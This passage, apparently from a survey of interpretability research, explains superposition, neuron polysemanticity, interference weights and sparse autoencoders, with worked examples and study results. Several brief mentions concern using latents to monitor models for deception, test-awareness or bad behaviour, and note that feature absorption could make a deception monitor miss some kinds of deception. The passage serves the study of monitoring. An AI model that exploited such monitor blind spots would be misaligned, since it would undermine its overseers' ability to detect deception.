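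The alternative is to give two features perpendicular directions and drop the third. Suppose each feature independently equals 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Dropping a feature causes an error whenever that feature is active, so the average squared error is 0.1. The triangle causes errors only when two or more features are active at once, and its average squared error is 0.0165. If each feature is active half the time, the triangle's error rises to 0.56, which is worse than the 0.5 from dropping a feature.

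Elhage and colleagues found the same dependence on sparsity, meaning how rarely features are active. In one experiment, a network had two dimensions for five features of unequal importance. When the features were always active, it stored the two most important at right angles and did not store the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never used superposition, because nothing removed the interference.

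In larger networks with equally important features, the feature directions often form small groups, such as opposite pairs, triangles and tetrahedra, with each group perpendicular to the others. The features in these experiments were independent, but features of real text are often correlated, which changes the arrangement. The experiments show that superposition can be the best solution to a compression problem, but not that language models use it.

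### Why high dimensions help

In a plane, a third direction has to overlap considerably with the first two. Random directions in thousands of dimensions barely overlap, since the cosine between two of them in d dimensions has a standard deviation of about 1/√d, or about 1/64 when d is 4,096.

These small overlaps add up. Suppose a model stores 100,000 features in random directions and 20 of them are active with strength 1. The reading for an inactive feature is the sum of 20 small overlaps, with a standard deviation of √20/64, or 0.07. A threshold of 0.5 separates active from inactive features almost perfectly. With 100 active features, the standard deviation is 0.16, and about 70 inactive features would cross the threshold by chance. With 1,000, it is 0.49, about as large as the threshold. The number of features active at once therefore limits the model much sooner than the number stored.

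The number of directions that fit depends on how much overlap is acceptable. If no cosine may exceed ε in size, a standard argument guarantees that random choice can find about

N = e^(dε²/4)

directions. For 4,096 dimensions, this gives about 28,000 directions when ε is 0.1, and about 6 × 10¹⁷ when it is 0.2. Careful arrangement can fit more.

*Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) estimates ε for dozens of open models from their embedding matrices. Most pairs of tokens are unrelated and have cosines near zero, while related pairs such as "cat" and "cats" have higher ones. Guha set ε at the mean cosine plus two standard deviations, as a rough boundary between unrelated and related pairs. The models fell into two classes. In the first, ε was below 0.1, and most of these models had more dimensions than those in the second. In the second, ε was above 0.2 and the average cosine was typically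 between 0.1 and 0.9, so the embeddings were not close to perpendicular. Nearly all models in the second class use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding.

For the first class, Guha defined representational capacity as an upper limit on the number of distinguishable directions, which embeddings, unembeddings and features have to share. The usual formula, based on random projections, greatly underestimated how tightly trained vectors can be packed. Guha replaced the number of vectors in this formula with the ratio of vectors to dimensions, which made the prediction error about 100 times smaller. Capacity depends exponentially on ε, so a small error in estimating ε greatly changes the capacity estimate.

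Larger models tended to have a smaller ε rather than the largest possible capacity. Guha leaves the reason open, but part of the decrease may come from the added dimensions alone. For random vectors, the mean plus two standard deviations is 2/√d, which falls from 0.063 at 1,024 dimensions to 0.022 at 8,192. The capacity estimate also assumes that features in the middle layers tolerate as much overlap as token embeddings do, which Guha calls a hypothesis. Capacity is therefore a rough measure of available room and gives little indication of how many features a model has learned.

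### Polysemantic neurons

Researchers first proposed superposition to explain why individual neurons were hard to interpret. A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* recounts that one neuron in an image model responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Anthropic's series Transformer Circuits Thread describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. If a network has more features than neurons, some neurons have to take part in several features, and under superposition those features can be unrelated.

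However, neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that features can be perpendicular to each other without lining up with neurons. For example, a layer with two neurons could store one feature along (0.6, 0.8) and another along (−0.8, 0.6). Both neurons would respond to both features, even though the features are perpendicular and the layer has a dimension for each.

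Many researchers turned to studying learned features with sparse autoencoders because they believed that individual neurons were too mixed to interpret. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to establish that belief, but in October 2026 he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it was mistaken. He re-examines a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019 in InceptionV1, an image model. A car feature in one layer appeared to spread across several dog neurons in the next, and they concluded that the network was storing the car there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons, and that he knows of no other published circuit of the kind they thought they had found.

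He also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in the new version, which had the same size and training data. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and the smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, instead of neurons that combined unrelated things. This is evidence against the idea that a shortage of neurons leads to arbitrary mixtures, at least in this image model. The toy networks could not form coarser neurons this way, because their features were independent and shared no broader category.

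Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new functions from old ones during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call its inputs unrelated. But a determined observer can find a chain of associations between almost any two things. Watching a neuron during training is a better test than explaining it afterwards, because the observer can check whether the intermediate steps occurred.

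### How clean are language models' neurons?

Cammarata's figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B and count neuron poles, the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Earlier studies found neurons much harder to interpret. In 2023, a rater at Anthropic gave the median neuron in a one-layer model 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

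The new percentages depend on the layer, the cutoff for ignoring weak activations, and what counts as one concept. One neuron, for instance, activates strongly on text about the Titanic and weakly on text about other voyages and steam engines. The tools also make mistakes. This neuron often detects that the word "boat" is about to appear, but the audit covered only the preceding text, so those cases were listed as unrelated. Cammarata examined small samples of strong activations more closely and puts the share that are not arbitrary mixtures nearer 97%. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis and asks readers to treat any single score as a rough guide.

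In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested neurons more systematically. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many alternative MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. The researchers found that most neurons had a single function or one that mattered far more than the rest, but they accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

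Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Using these descriptions, another model could distinguish passages where a neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This is fairly easy because random text rarely resembles what the neuron detects. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from its description. This undid 73% of the recoverable damage, so the descriptions capture much of what strong activations do.

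Two replies question how far these results extend. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with model size in the three other families of dense (non-mixture-of-experts) models. A larger model may therefore be harder to understand even if its neurons are more selective, because each prediction depends on more of them.

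The 2.9% result also left out the shared expert, an MLP that processes every token. Including it raises the share of active neurons that Goodfire's rule keeps from 7.8% to about 18%, according to inneratom-ai. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the model assigns tokens to experts. inneratom-ai has not yet checked whether this is also true of Goodfire's model.

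The other reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), argues that the results may depend on the texts used. A neuron with one function in ordinary text may behave differently on a jailbreak, on gibberish or on a pattern that the model has to learn from the prompt. Such inputs matter because one purpose of interpretability is to predict how models behave in unfamiliar situations. The neuron in the Titanic example has a clear description for familiar text, but someone still has to test whether it holds for unfamiliar text.

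### Judging a neuron by what it writes

A neuron that fires on unrelated texts may still have the same effect each time. Its output is a fixed vector multiplied by its activation, so the context can change only the strength and sign of what it adds to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap therefore judge neurons mainly by this output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026). They interpret it with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a linear map that shows which words a vector makes the model more likely to produce, either next or later in the text.

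One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in another about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron adds "John". An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention the name, which is what the two cases have in common.

Shone and Dunlap revisit three objections to studying neurons. The first is that neurons mix unrelated concepts, but they found that a neuron contributed two at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The second is that layers represent concepts differently. They tested this by moving neurons' outputs from one layer to another, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. The third is that facts are spread over many neurons. They agree that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but found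 that most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact.

These findings make neurons more useful to study, but they don't show that each one responds to a coherent set of inputs. The "John" neuron could count as polysemantic under the usual definition, which concerns what a neuron responds to, even though its output has one function. Some of the disagreement with older studies may therefore be about whether to judge a neuron by its inputs or its outputs.

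### Interference in the weights

Even if every neuron had one function, the weights connecting parts of the network could still interfere with each other. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studied this in an artificial setting. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026) demonstrated it in a transformer trained on text and code. That model has one layer, a 256-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens.

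Turner and colleagues' main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", in which the token "E" follows "IN". The embedding of "IN" affects the score of every possible next token through a dot product with that token's column in the unembedding matrix. They call each of these dot products a virtual weight. There is one for each pair of tokens, which makes 4,096 × 4,096, or about 16.8 million, but the embedding and unembedding matrices together contain only 2.1 million numbers. Training therefore can't adjust each virtual weight independently, and a change that improves one also changes others.

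The largest virtual weight from "IN" raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make predictions worse. It does little harm because other parts of the model lower that score. The correct prediction, "E", also comes from several parts of the model combined. The direct path from the input scores " Mrs" highest, attention scores "ely" highest, and the MLP scores "ATION" highest, but all three score "E" fairly highly.

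Turner and colleagues then expanded the whole model into about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, learned features and outputs. They measured each weight's effectiveness, or how much it changes the output. For a sample of the weights, they also measured helpfulness, or how much the loss rises when the weight is removed. A large weight was not necessarily effective. The "utions" weight, for example, was about 1,000 times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". The vast majority of the most effective weights were helpful, while moderately effective ones included both helpful and harmful weights.

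Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (a unit of prediction error), from roughly 3.3. Removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But almost half the sampled weights were helpful on average, so removing interference did not leave a small, readable circuit. An estimated 2.4% of the weights would preserve 90% of the total benefit, but preserving 99% would take 13.6%, or about 45 million weights for a model with 2.9 million parameters.

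This study is good evidence that compressing many connections into few dimensions harms a real, if tiny, language model. The "utions" example is especially convincing because it involves only tokens, so it doesn't depend on how researchers define features or interpret neurons. But the loss was still falling when training stopped, so longer training might have reduced some of the harmful weights. The amount of interference in a large model could also be quite different.

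### Readable neurons in a crowded stream

Readable neurons are compatible with superposition in the residual stream, and may even require it. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or about 459,000 neurons. Each one writes along its own vector in a 4,096-dimensional space, so even the vectors from a single layer can't all be perpendicular. If most neurons write one concept each, and many of those concepts are different, the residual stream has to carry more concepts than it has dimensions. Shone and Dunlap found that outputs mean roughly the same in most layers, which strengthens this argument because a later layer can't simply reuse the same directions for other concepts.

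Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, makes a similar division with a different argument. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater. Linsefors doesn't expect it among the MLP neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much noise and correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. Linsefors also notes that a method for splitting a model's weights into components found fewer active components than neurons in the MLPs.

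A model with this design could still store more facts than it has neurons by using a different combination of the same neurons for each fact, much as words use different combinations of letters. Shone and Dunlap's result on facts is consistent with this, since each fact involved many neurons with related meanings.

The conflict over neurons is more direct. Turner and colleagues start from the view that neurons tend to be polysemantic, and replace them with learned features before expanding the weights. Cammarata considers this replacement mostly unnecessary. Several of the learned features were also polysemantic, and Turner and colleagues suspect that the weights would look simpler if researchers described the model in other units. If Cammarata is right, the model's own neurons are an obvious candidate for those units. However, his evidence comes from much larger language models, and Turner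 and colleagues' model is closer in design to the one-layer model whose median neuron scored 0 out of 14.

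## What do sparse autoencoders find, and are their features the model's own?

If a model's neurons each respond to too many unrelated things to interpret, researchers need other units. Since 2023 they have often looked for these with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which Engels and colleagues used to find the weekday circles. An SAE rebuilds each activation from a few directions in a large learned dictionary. It needs no labelled examples, so it can pick out properties that nobody thought to look for. Papers often call the dictionary entries "features", which implies that the model itself uses them, so "latents" is a more neutral term.

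### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two layers. The encoder computes one number for each latent, which is how strongly that latent fires on the activation x. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction by that number and adds up the results:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Here W is the encoder's table of weights, with one row per latent, z₁ is the strength of the first latent and d₁ its direction, b and c are lists of constants, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The ReLU switches off every latent with a negative reading, which is most of them. Training adjusts the weights, directions and constants to minimise

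loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which increases with the strength of each active latent, and λ sets its weight. Because the dictionary has more directions than the activation has dimensions, many combinations of directions can rebuild the same activation, and the penalty favours those with a small total strength. The formula assumes that every direction has length one. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty just by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate.

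Suppose the activation is (2, 0.1) and the dictionary has the three directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). For simplicity, let the encoder's rows equal these directions, let every entry of b be −0.2, and let c be zero. The dot products are 2, 0.1 and −1.28. Adding b gives 1.8, −0.1 and −1.48, and the ReLU leaves 1.8, 0 and 0. Only the first latent fires, and the reconstruction is (1.8, 0). The squared error is 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.18 and the loss is 0.23.

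The constant −0.2 removed the weak second reading, which may have been noise, but it also shrank the strong first one. The penalty encourages this shrinkage because it is lower when readings are smaller. Later designs are meant to avoid it. A TopK SAE has no penalty and keeps only the k largest readings. With k = 1 and no constants, the reconstruction in the example would be (2, 0), with an error of only 0.01. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) used a TopK SAE on a transformer trained on recordings of neural activity. A JumpReLU SAE, the kind used in *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), learns a threshold for each latent and leaves any reading above it unchanged. Its penalty depends on how many latents are active, not on how large their readings are. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) lists eight designs that appeared between October 2023 and December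 2024.

### Naming the latents

A trained SAE provides numbered directions without names. To name a latent, researchers collect the texts on which it fires most strongly and look for what they have in common. Large dictionaries have millions of latents, so a language model usually does this and writes a short description of each. To test a description, researchers have a model use it to predict how strongly the latent will fire on new text, then compare the predictions with the actual values.

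Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, also had a language model grade how well a latent's description fit individual passages, from 0 if it had nothing to do with the text to 3 if it cleanly identified the words on which the latent fired. These grades measure specificity (whether the concept is present when the latent fires) but not sensitivity (whether the latent fires when the concept is present). Sensitivity is harder to test because it requires an unbiased sample of texts about the concept.

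Automatic descriptions can also be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989 but was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors".

### From Arabic script to errors in code

Anthropic's first detailed study, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), used a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. The team had first tried to train models that don't need an SAE by allowing only a few neurons to be active at once, but the neurons were still polysemantic. This is because a neuron that responds to more than one kind of text can give better predictions. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of text, each followed by a different token, and the model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron is on for only one kind, the model predicts that token perfectly but has to guess among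 three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for two kinds, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69.

The team trained its SAEs, which had between 512 and 131,072 latents, on 8 billion activations. In the dictionary they studied most closely, which had 4,096 latents, one fired on Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent fired, and 98% of those on which it fired strongly. It did not fire on some Arabic, such as the prefix "al-", which activated a different latent. When the researchers set the latent to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. When they held it at its maximum while the model continued the sequence 1 to 10, the output shifted towards Arabic script.

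These effects are good evidence that the model uses this direction, because the SAE learned only from activations, not from the model's output. Searching through neurons would have missed the direction, since the neuron most similar to the latent responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Bricken and colleagues also trained an SAE on a second transformer that differed only in its random starting weights. This second SAE had a very similar latent, with a correlation of 0.91.

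Templeton and colleagues then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents fired on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Some latents were dead, meaning that they did not fire once in a sample of 10 million tokens. These made up 2% of the latents in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest.

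One famous latent fired on the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest responses were nearly all to mentions of the bridge, and it also fired on images of the bridge and on text about it in several other languages. When the researchers clamped the latent at ten times its usual maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

To clamp a latent, researchers run the SAE, replace that latent's strength with a chosen value, decode the result and add back the part of the input the SAE failed to reconstruct. In the example with three directions, the missing part was (0.2, 0.1), so clamping the first latent at 5 gives (5, 0) + (0.2, 0.1) = (5.2, 0.1). Clamping steers along the latent's direction by the amount needed to bring the latent to the chosen strength.

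A latent for errors in code fired when a Python program misspelled the variable "right" as "rihgt", and on the same mistake in two other programming languages, but not when the misspelling occurred in English prose. It also fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs, so it detected more than misspellings. Clamping the latent at three times its maximum activation made the model report an error in correct code. Clamping it at a large negative value made the model ignore a real bug and give the output that the program would have produced without the bug.

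Templeton and colleagues checked whether the SAE had merely rediscovered neurons. For 82% of a random sample of latents, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent. Random latents were also easier to interpret than random neurons. However, Templeton and colleagues judged neurons by the texts that activate them, while Shone and Dunlap judge them mainly by what the neurons write.

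The team chose its detailed examples because they were easy to interpret, and said it had no rigorous way to tell whether latents in general capture the model's computations. It also found latents for deception, flattery and power-seeking, but cautioned that a model can represent lying without lying itself.

### Latents against ordinary probes

A few good examples can't show that a whole dictionary matches the model's concepts, and there is no list of the model's true concepts to compare it with. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested whether SAEs help with a practical task. If latents correspond to the model's concepts, a probe on a few latents should need less training data than a probe on the raw activation, and accidental patterns in the data should mislead it less often.

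The researchers collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. For each dataset, they used published SAEs for Google's Gemma-2-9B, chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on them. The baselines were five standard methods applied directly to the model's activations. In the main comparison, the researchers used validation data to choose the best method for each dataset and scored only that method on the test data, so the test results could not influence the choice. They then tested whether adding SAE probes to the available methods improved the scores.

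SAE probes did not help when data was plentiful and balanced. An SAE probe was the chosen method for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes also didn't help when there were as few as two training examples or when one class made up only 5% of the data. Compared directly with logistic regression, an SAE probe had no advantage when the researchers flipped up to half of the training labels, and it often did worse when the test texts were in another language or style. One latent that detected the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not fire on the French phrase.

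An earlier Anthropic study, which used one dataset and combined information from all the tokens in a text, had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes. When Kantamneni and colleagues let SAE probes combine information this way on 60 datasets, the share on which they beat the baseline rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the baseline could still use only the last token. Once it could also combine information from all the tokens, the share fell to 8.7%. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the team recalls that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared when it looked hard for a strong baseline.

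The most favourable result came from a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with a quarter of the labels. Measured against the vote, one latent that fired on ungrammatical text was about as accurate as logistic regression. It was considerably more accurate on the sentences with apparently wrong labels, so it must have been somewhat less accurate on the rest. A probe with thousands of weights can learn systematic mistakes in its labels, whereas a single latent can hardly do so.

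In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results on detecting harmful intent in prompts. They tested probes on new kinds of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They had expected probes built from a few SAE latents to handle unfamiliar prompts better than ordinary linear probes, but the linear probes were nearly perfect and the SAE probes did worse. Partly because of this, the team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

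### Detecting and steering concepts in AxBench

SAEs might still be better at changing a model's behaviour than at classifying text. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both uses on two Gemma models. The concepts came from the descriptions of published SAE latents, 500 for each of four layers. For each concept, a language model wrote responses that included it, and these were contrasted with ordinary responses. Methods that learn from labels had 144 examples per concept. The classification test also included misleading examples in which a related word had a different meaning.

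The steering test measured whether each method could make the Gemma model bring the concept into its answers to unrelated instructions. A judge model gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
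|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. Much of the SAEs' weakness in detection came from bad descriptions, since using the training examples to choose a latent raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917. Wu and colleagues note that automatic descriptions tend to focus on single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. But counting words did about as well as the better-chosen latents, so a high detection score is weak evidence that a method has found the model's own concepts.

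Choosing latents with training examples didn't improve steering, so bad descriptions are less likely to explain the poor steering results. The latents still steered better than linear probes, even though the probes were among the best at detecting concepts. As with truth directions, directions that detected a concept well were often poor at changing the output.

Jørgensen and Hansen replied in 2026 with a different way of naming latents. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They looked for latents that fired often in posts with a given tag and rarely in others, removed those with little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, steering with these latents scored about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, but still below prompting. Scores fell only modestly without the check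 on output effects, so latents that fired mainly on a topic usually also steered the model towards it.

This shows that some latents steer well, but not that a typical one does, because the method kept only the best matches. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with latents "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for practical control. They suggest using it to check whether a latent's name is correct.

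### Random networks and known answers

A latent with a good description may reflect a pattern in the text that the model never learned to use. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. SAEs for these transformers received automatic interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs for trained models.

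A random network still passes on information about its input, so its activations for "Monday" differ from those for "Tuesday". An SAE can learn a latent that fires on "Monday", and a language model can easily describe it. A high score is therefore evidence that a latent responds to a recognisable pattern, but not that the network uses that pattern. The interventions on the latents for Arabic and for errors in code are better evidence of use, because a random network has no sensible behaviour for them to change.

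Researchers can also test SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features in such a test, although their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance. The result may depend partly on how the artificial features were arranged, but it shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong features. The 65% of variance explained in Claude 3 Sonnet therefore isn't, by itself, evidence that the latents found there are the model's own features.

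### Different seeds, different dictionaries

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different features. If a dictionary were a list of the model's own features, both should produce roughly the same list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed that sets an SAE's starting weights. For an MLP in Llama 3 8B, SAEs with about 131,000 latents shared only 30% of them. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs, even when equally sparse. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of splitting activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

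The latents that the dictionaries share may be the most important. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in another training run. The stable latents carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable latents contributed little individually, and most responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

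The unstable latents tended to lie in the same subspaces in every run, so they were not simply noise. For example, one run might describe a plane with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another might describe the same plane with (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). In such cases, the plane is a better candidate for something the model uses than any single latent in it. Gerasimov and colleagues also combined the distinct latents from several runs into one SAE, which was more stable and explained as much variance as before.

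### When a specific latent suppresses a general one

A latent can be stable and still be misleading. Suppose a model marks birds along the direction (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) for penguins, so the activation for a sparrow is (1, 0) and the one for a penguin is (1, 1). If an SAE learns these two directions, a penguin needs two latents with a total strength of 2. If it learns (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) instead, a penguin needs only the second latent, at a strength of 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct both activations perfectly, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty, so training favours it.

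In the second dictionary, the first latent fires on sparrows but not on penguins, although the model represents both as birds. The encoder can do this by giving that latent weights (1, −1), which yield 1 for a sparrow and 0 for a penguin. David Chanin and colleagues described this problem in 2024 and called it feature absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed part of the general one.

Absorption is hard to notice. The first latent fires only on texts about birds, so the latent would get a perfect score for specificity. Only a test of sensitivity would reveal that it doesn't fire on penguins. A linear probe avoids the problem, since a reading along (1, 0) gives 1 for both birds. Absorption matters if researchers use a latent to monitor a model. A latent for deception could fail to fire on one kind of deception because that kind has its own latent. A larger dictionary wouldn't necessarily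 help, since it has room for more specific latents.

### Why an SAE cuts a curve into pieces

The sparsity penalty also affects concepts that lie on a curve. An SAE could cover the plane of the weekday circle with four latents, pointing right, up, left and down. On a circle of radius 1, a day at 45 degrees would need two of these latents, with a total strength of 1.41. If each weekday had its own latent, every day would need only one, with a strength of 1. Because this lowers the penalty, an SAE with enough latents tends to split the circle into separate latents for each day, which is why Engels and colleagues had to group latents before they could see the circle.

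The design of an SAE affects which features it finds. Hindupur and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, argue that each design is based on an assumption about how concepts are arranged and may miss concepts arranged differently. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it suits concepts that such a boundary can separate. TopK SAEs suit concepts that differ in angle, and their design is also based on the assumption that all concepts need the same number of dimensions.

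In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) say that an SAE captures a curve properly when a small, fixed group of latents can reconstruct every point on it, and the group is no larger than the number of dimensions the curve occupies. They describe how an SAE can fail by shattering the curve, so that separate latents cover separate stretches, or by diluting it across many overlapping latents.

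The team trained SAEs of five designs on Llama 3.1 8B and examined concepts such as temperature, colour, years and weekdays. They mostly found dilution rather than compact groups of latents. The reconstruction of a curve kept improving as they added latents, even when there were already many more latents than dimensions in the curve. Most of the SAEs represented years with some latents that fired once every ten years, tracking the last digit, and others that carried information about the decade.

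The curve is present in the latents' combined activity, but no single latent reveals it. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains some of the earlier failures. Two training runs can divide the same curve in different places and so learn different latents. Clamping one latent can push an activation off the curve instead of along it. Curves are unlikely to explain all the differences between seeds, however, because many unstable latents respond to rare surface patterns.

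### Finding what nobody labelled

The comparisons with probes all start from a concept that someone has named, so they don't test an SAE's main advantage, which is that it can find concepts no one has named. As of late 2026, there is a better case for using latents as hypotheses to test than for treating a dictionary as a list of the model's features. A latent is a good candidate for a feature of the model if it reappears across random seeds, fires on new texts as its description predicts, and has the expected effect when clamped. But the dictionary as a whole also reflects the random seed, the sparsity penalty and the SAE's design.

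Bhalla and colleagues grouped latents by whether they tended to fire together or exclude one another, after accounting for how often each one fired. This separated known concepts better than grouping latents with similar directions, because latents for different parts of a curve can point in quite different directions. The method recovered temperature, colour and political bias without labels. It also found a group nobody was looking for, which tracked the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific texts. Interventions would be needed to test whether the model uses this information. The researchers call the method a workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the groups unreliable.

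Discoveries made with SAEs should also be compared with baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that a latent for punctuation could distinguish human text from ChatGPT text with an AUROC of 0.82. This led them to a flaw in the dataset, in which ChatGPT's texts more often ended with a full stop. They later found that they could have discovered this without an SAE. When they ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation. But latents can separate clues that a probe may combine into a single direction.

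Anthropic uses SAEs to investigate worrying behaviour in its models, according to Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) in *Circuits Updates*. Researchers start from a conversation in which the model behaved badly and look for important latents that fired during it. These latents often indicate more general tendencies, such as distress or awareness of being tested, which the researchers can look for in other conversations. Finding the important latents is difficult because even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of latent readings, many of them about grammar or particular words.

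To reduce this number, Der and colleagues averaged the residual stream over the tokens in each conversation turn and trained an SAE on the averages. They compared this turn-averaged SAE with an ordinary one on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. In one example, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the model answered 95 instead of 88. The strongest latents in the ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest in the turn-averaged SAE concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

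A language model then judged both kinds of SAE on a larger set of turns. It picked the right turn from ten candidates 95% of the time with the ordinary latents, which often reveal exact words, and 74% of the time with the turn-averaged ones. But it preferred the turn-averaged latents as a complete description of the turn in 77% of cases. These preliminary results measure how well the latents summarise a conversation, but don't test whether the latents caused the model's answer or whether a language model reading the conversation alone would have found the same things.

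## Can activations be translated into words?

Naming SAE latents takes a separate step, and the names can be wrong. Other methods turn an activation into words directly. Some reuse the model's unembedding matrix, which converts activations into scores for tokens. Others train a second language model to describe the activation in sentences.

### The logit lens

A model normally applies its unembedding matrix only after the last layer. In 2020, a researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, which applies the matrix to earlier layers too. Logits are the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. For the prompt "The day after Monday is", the logit lens can show whether "Tuesday" already has the highest logit halfway through the model.

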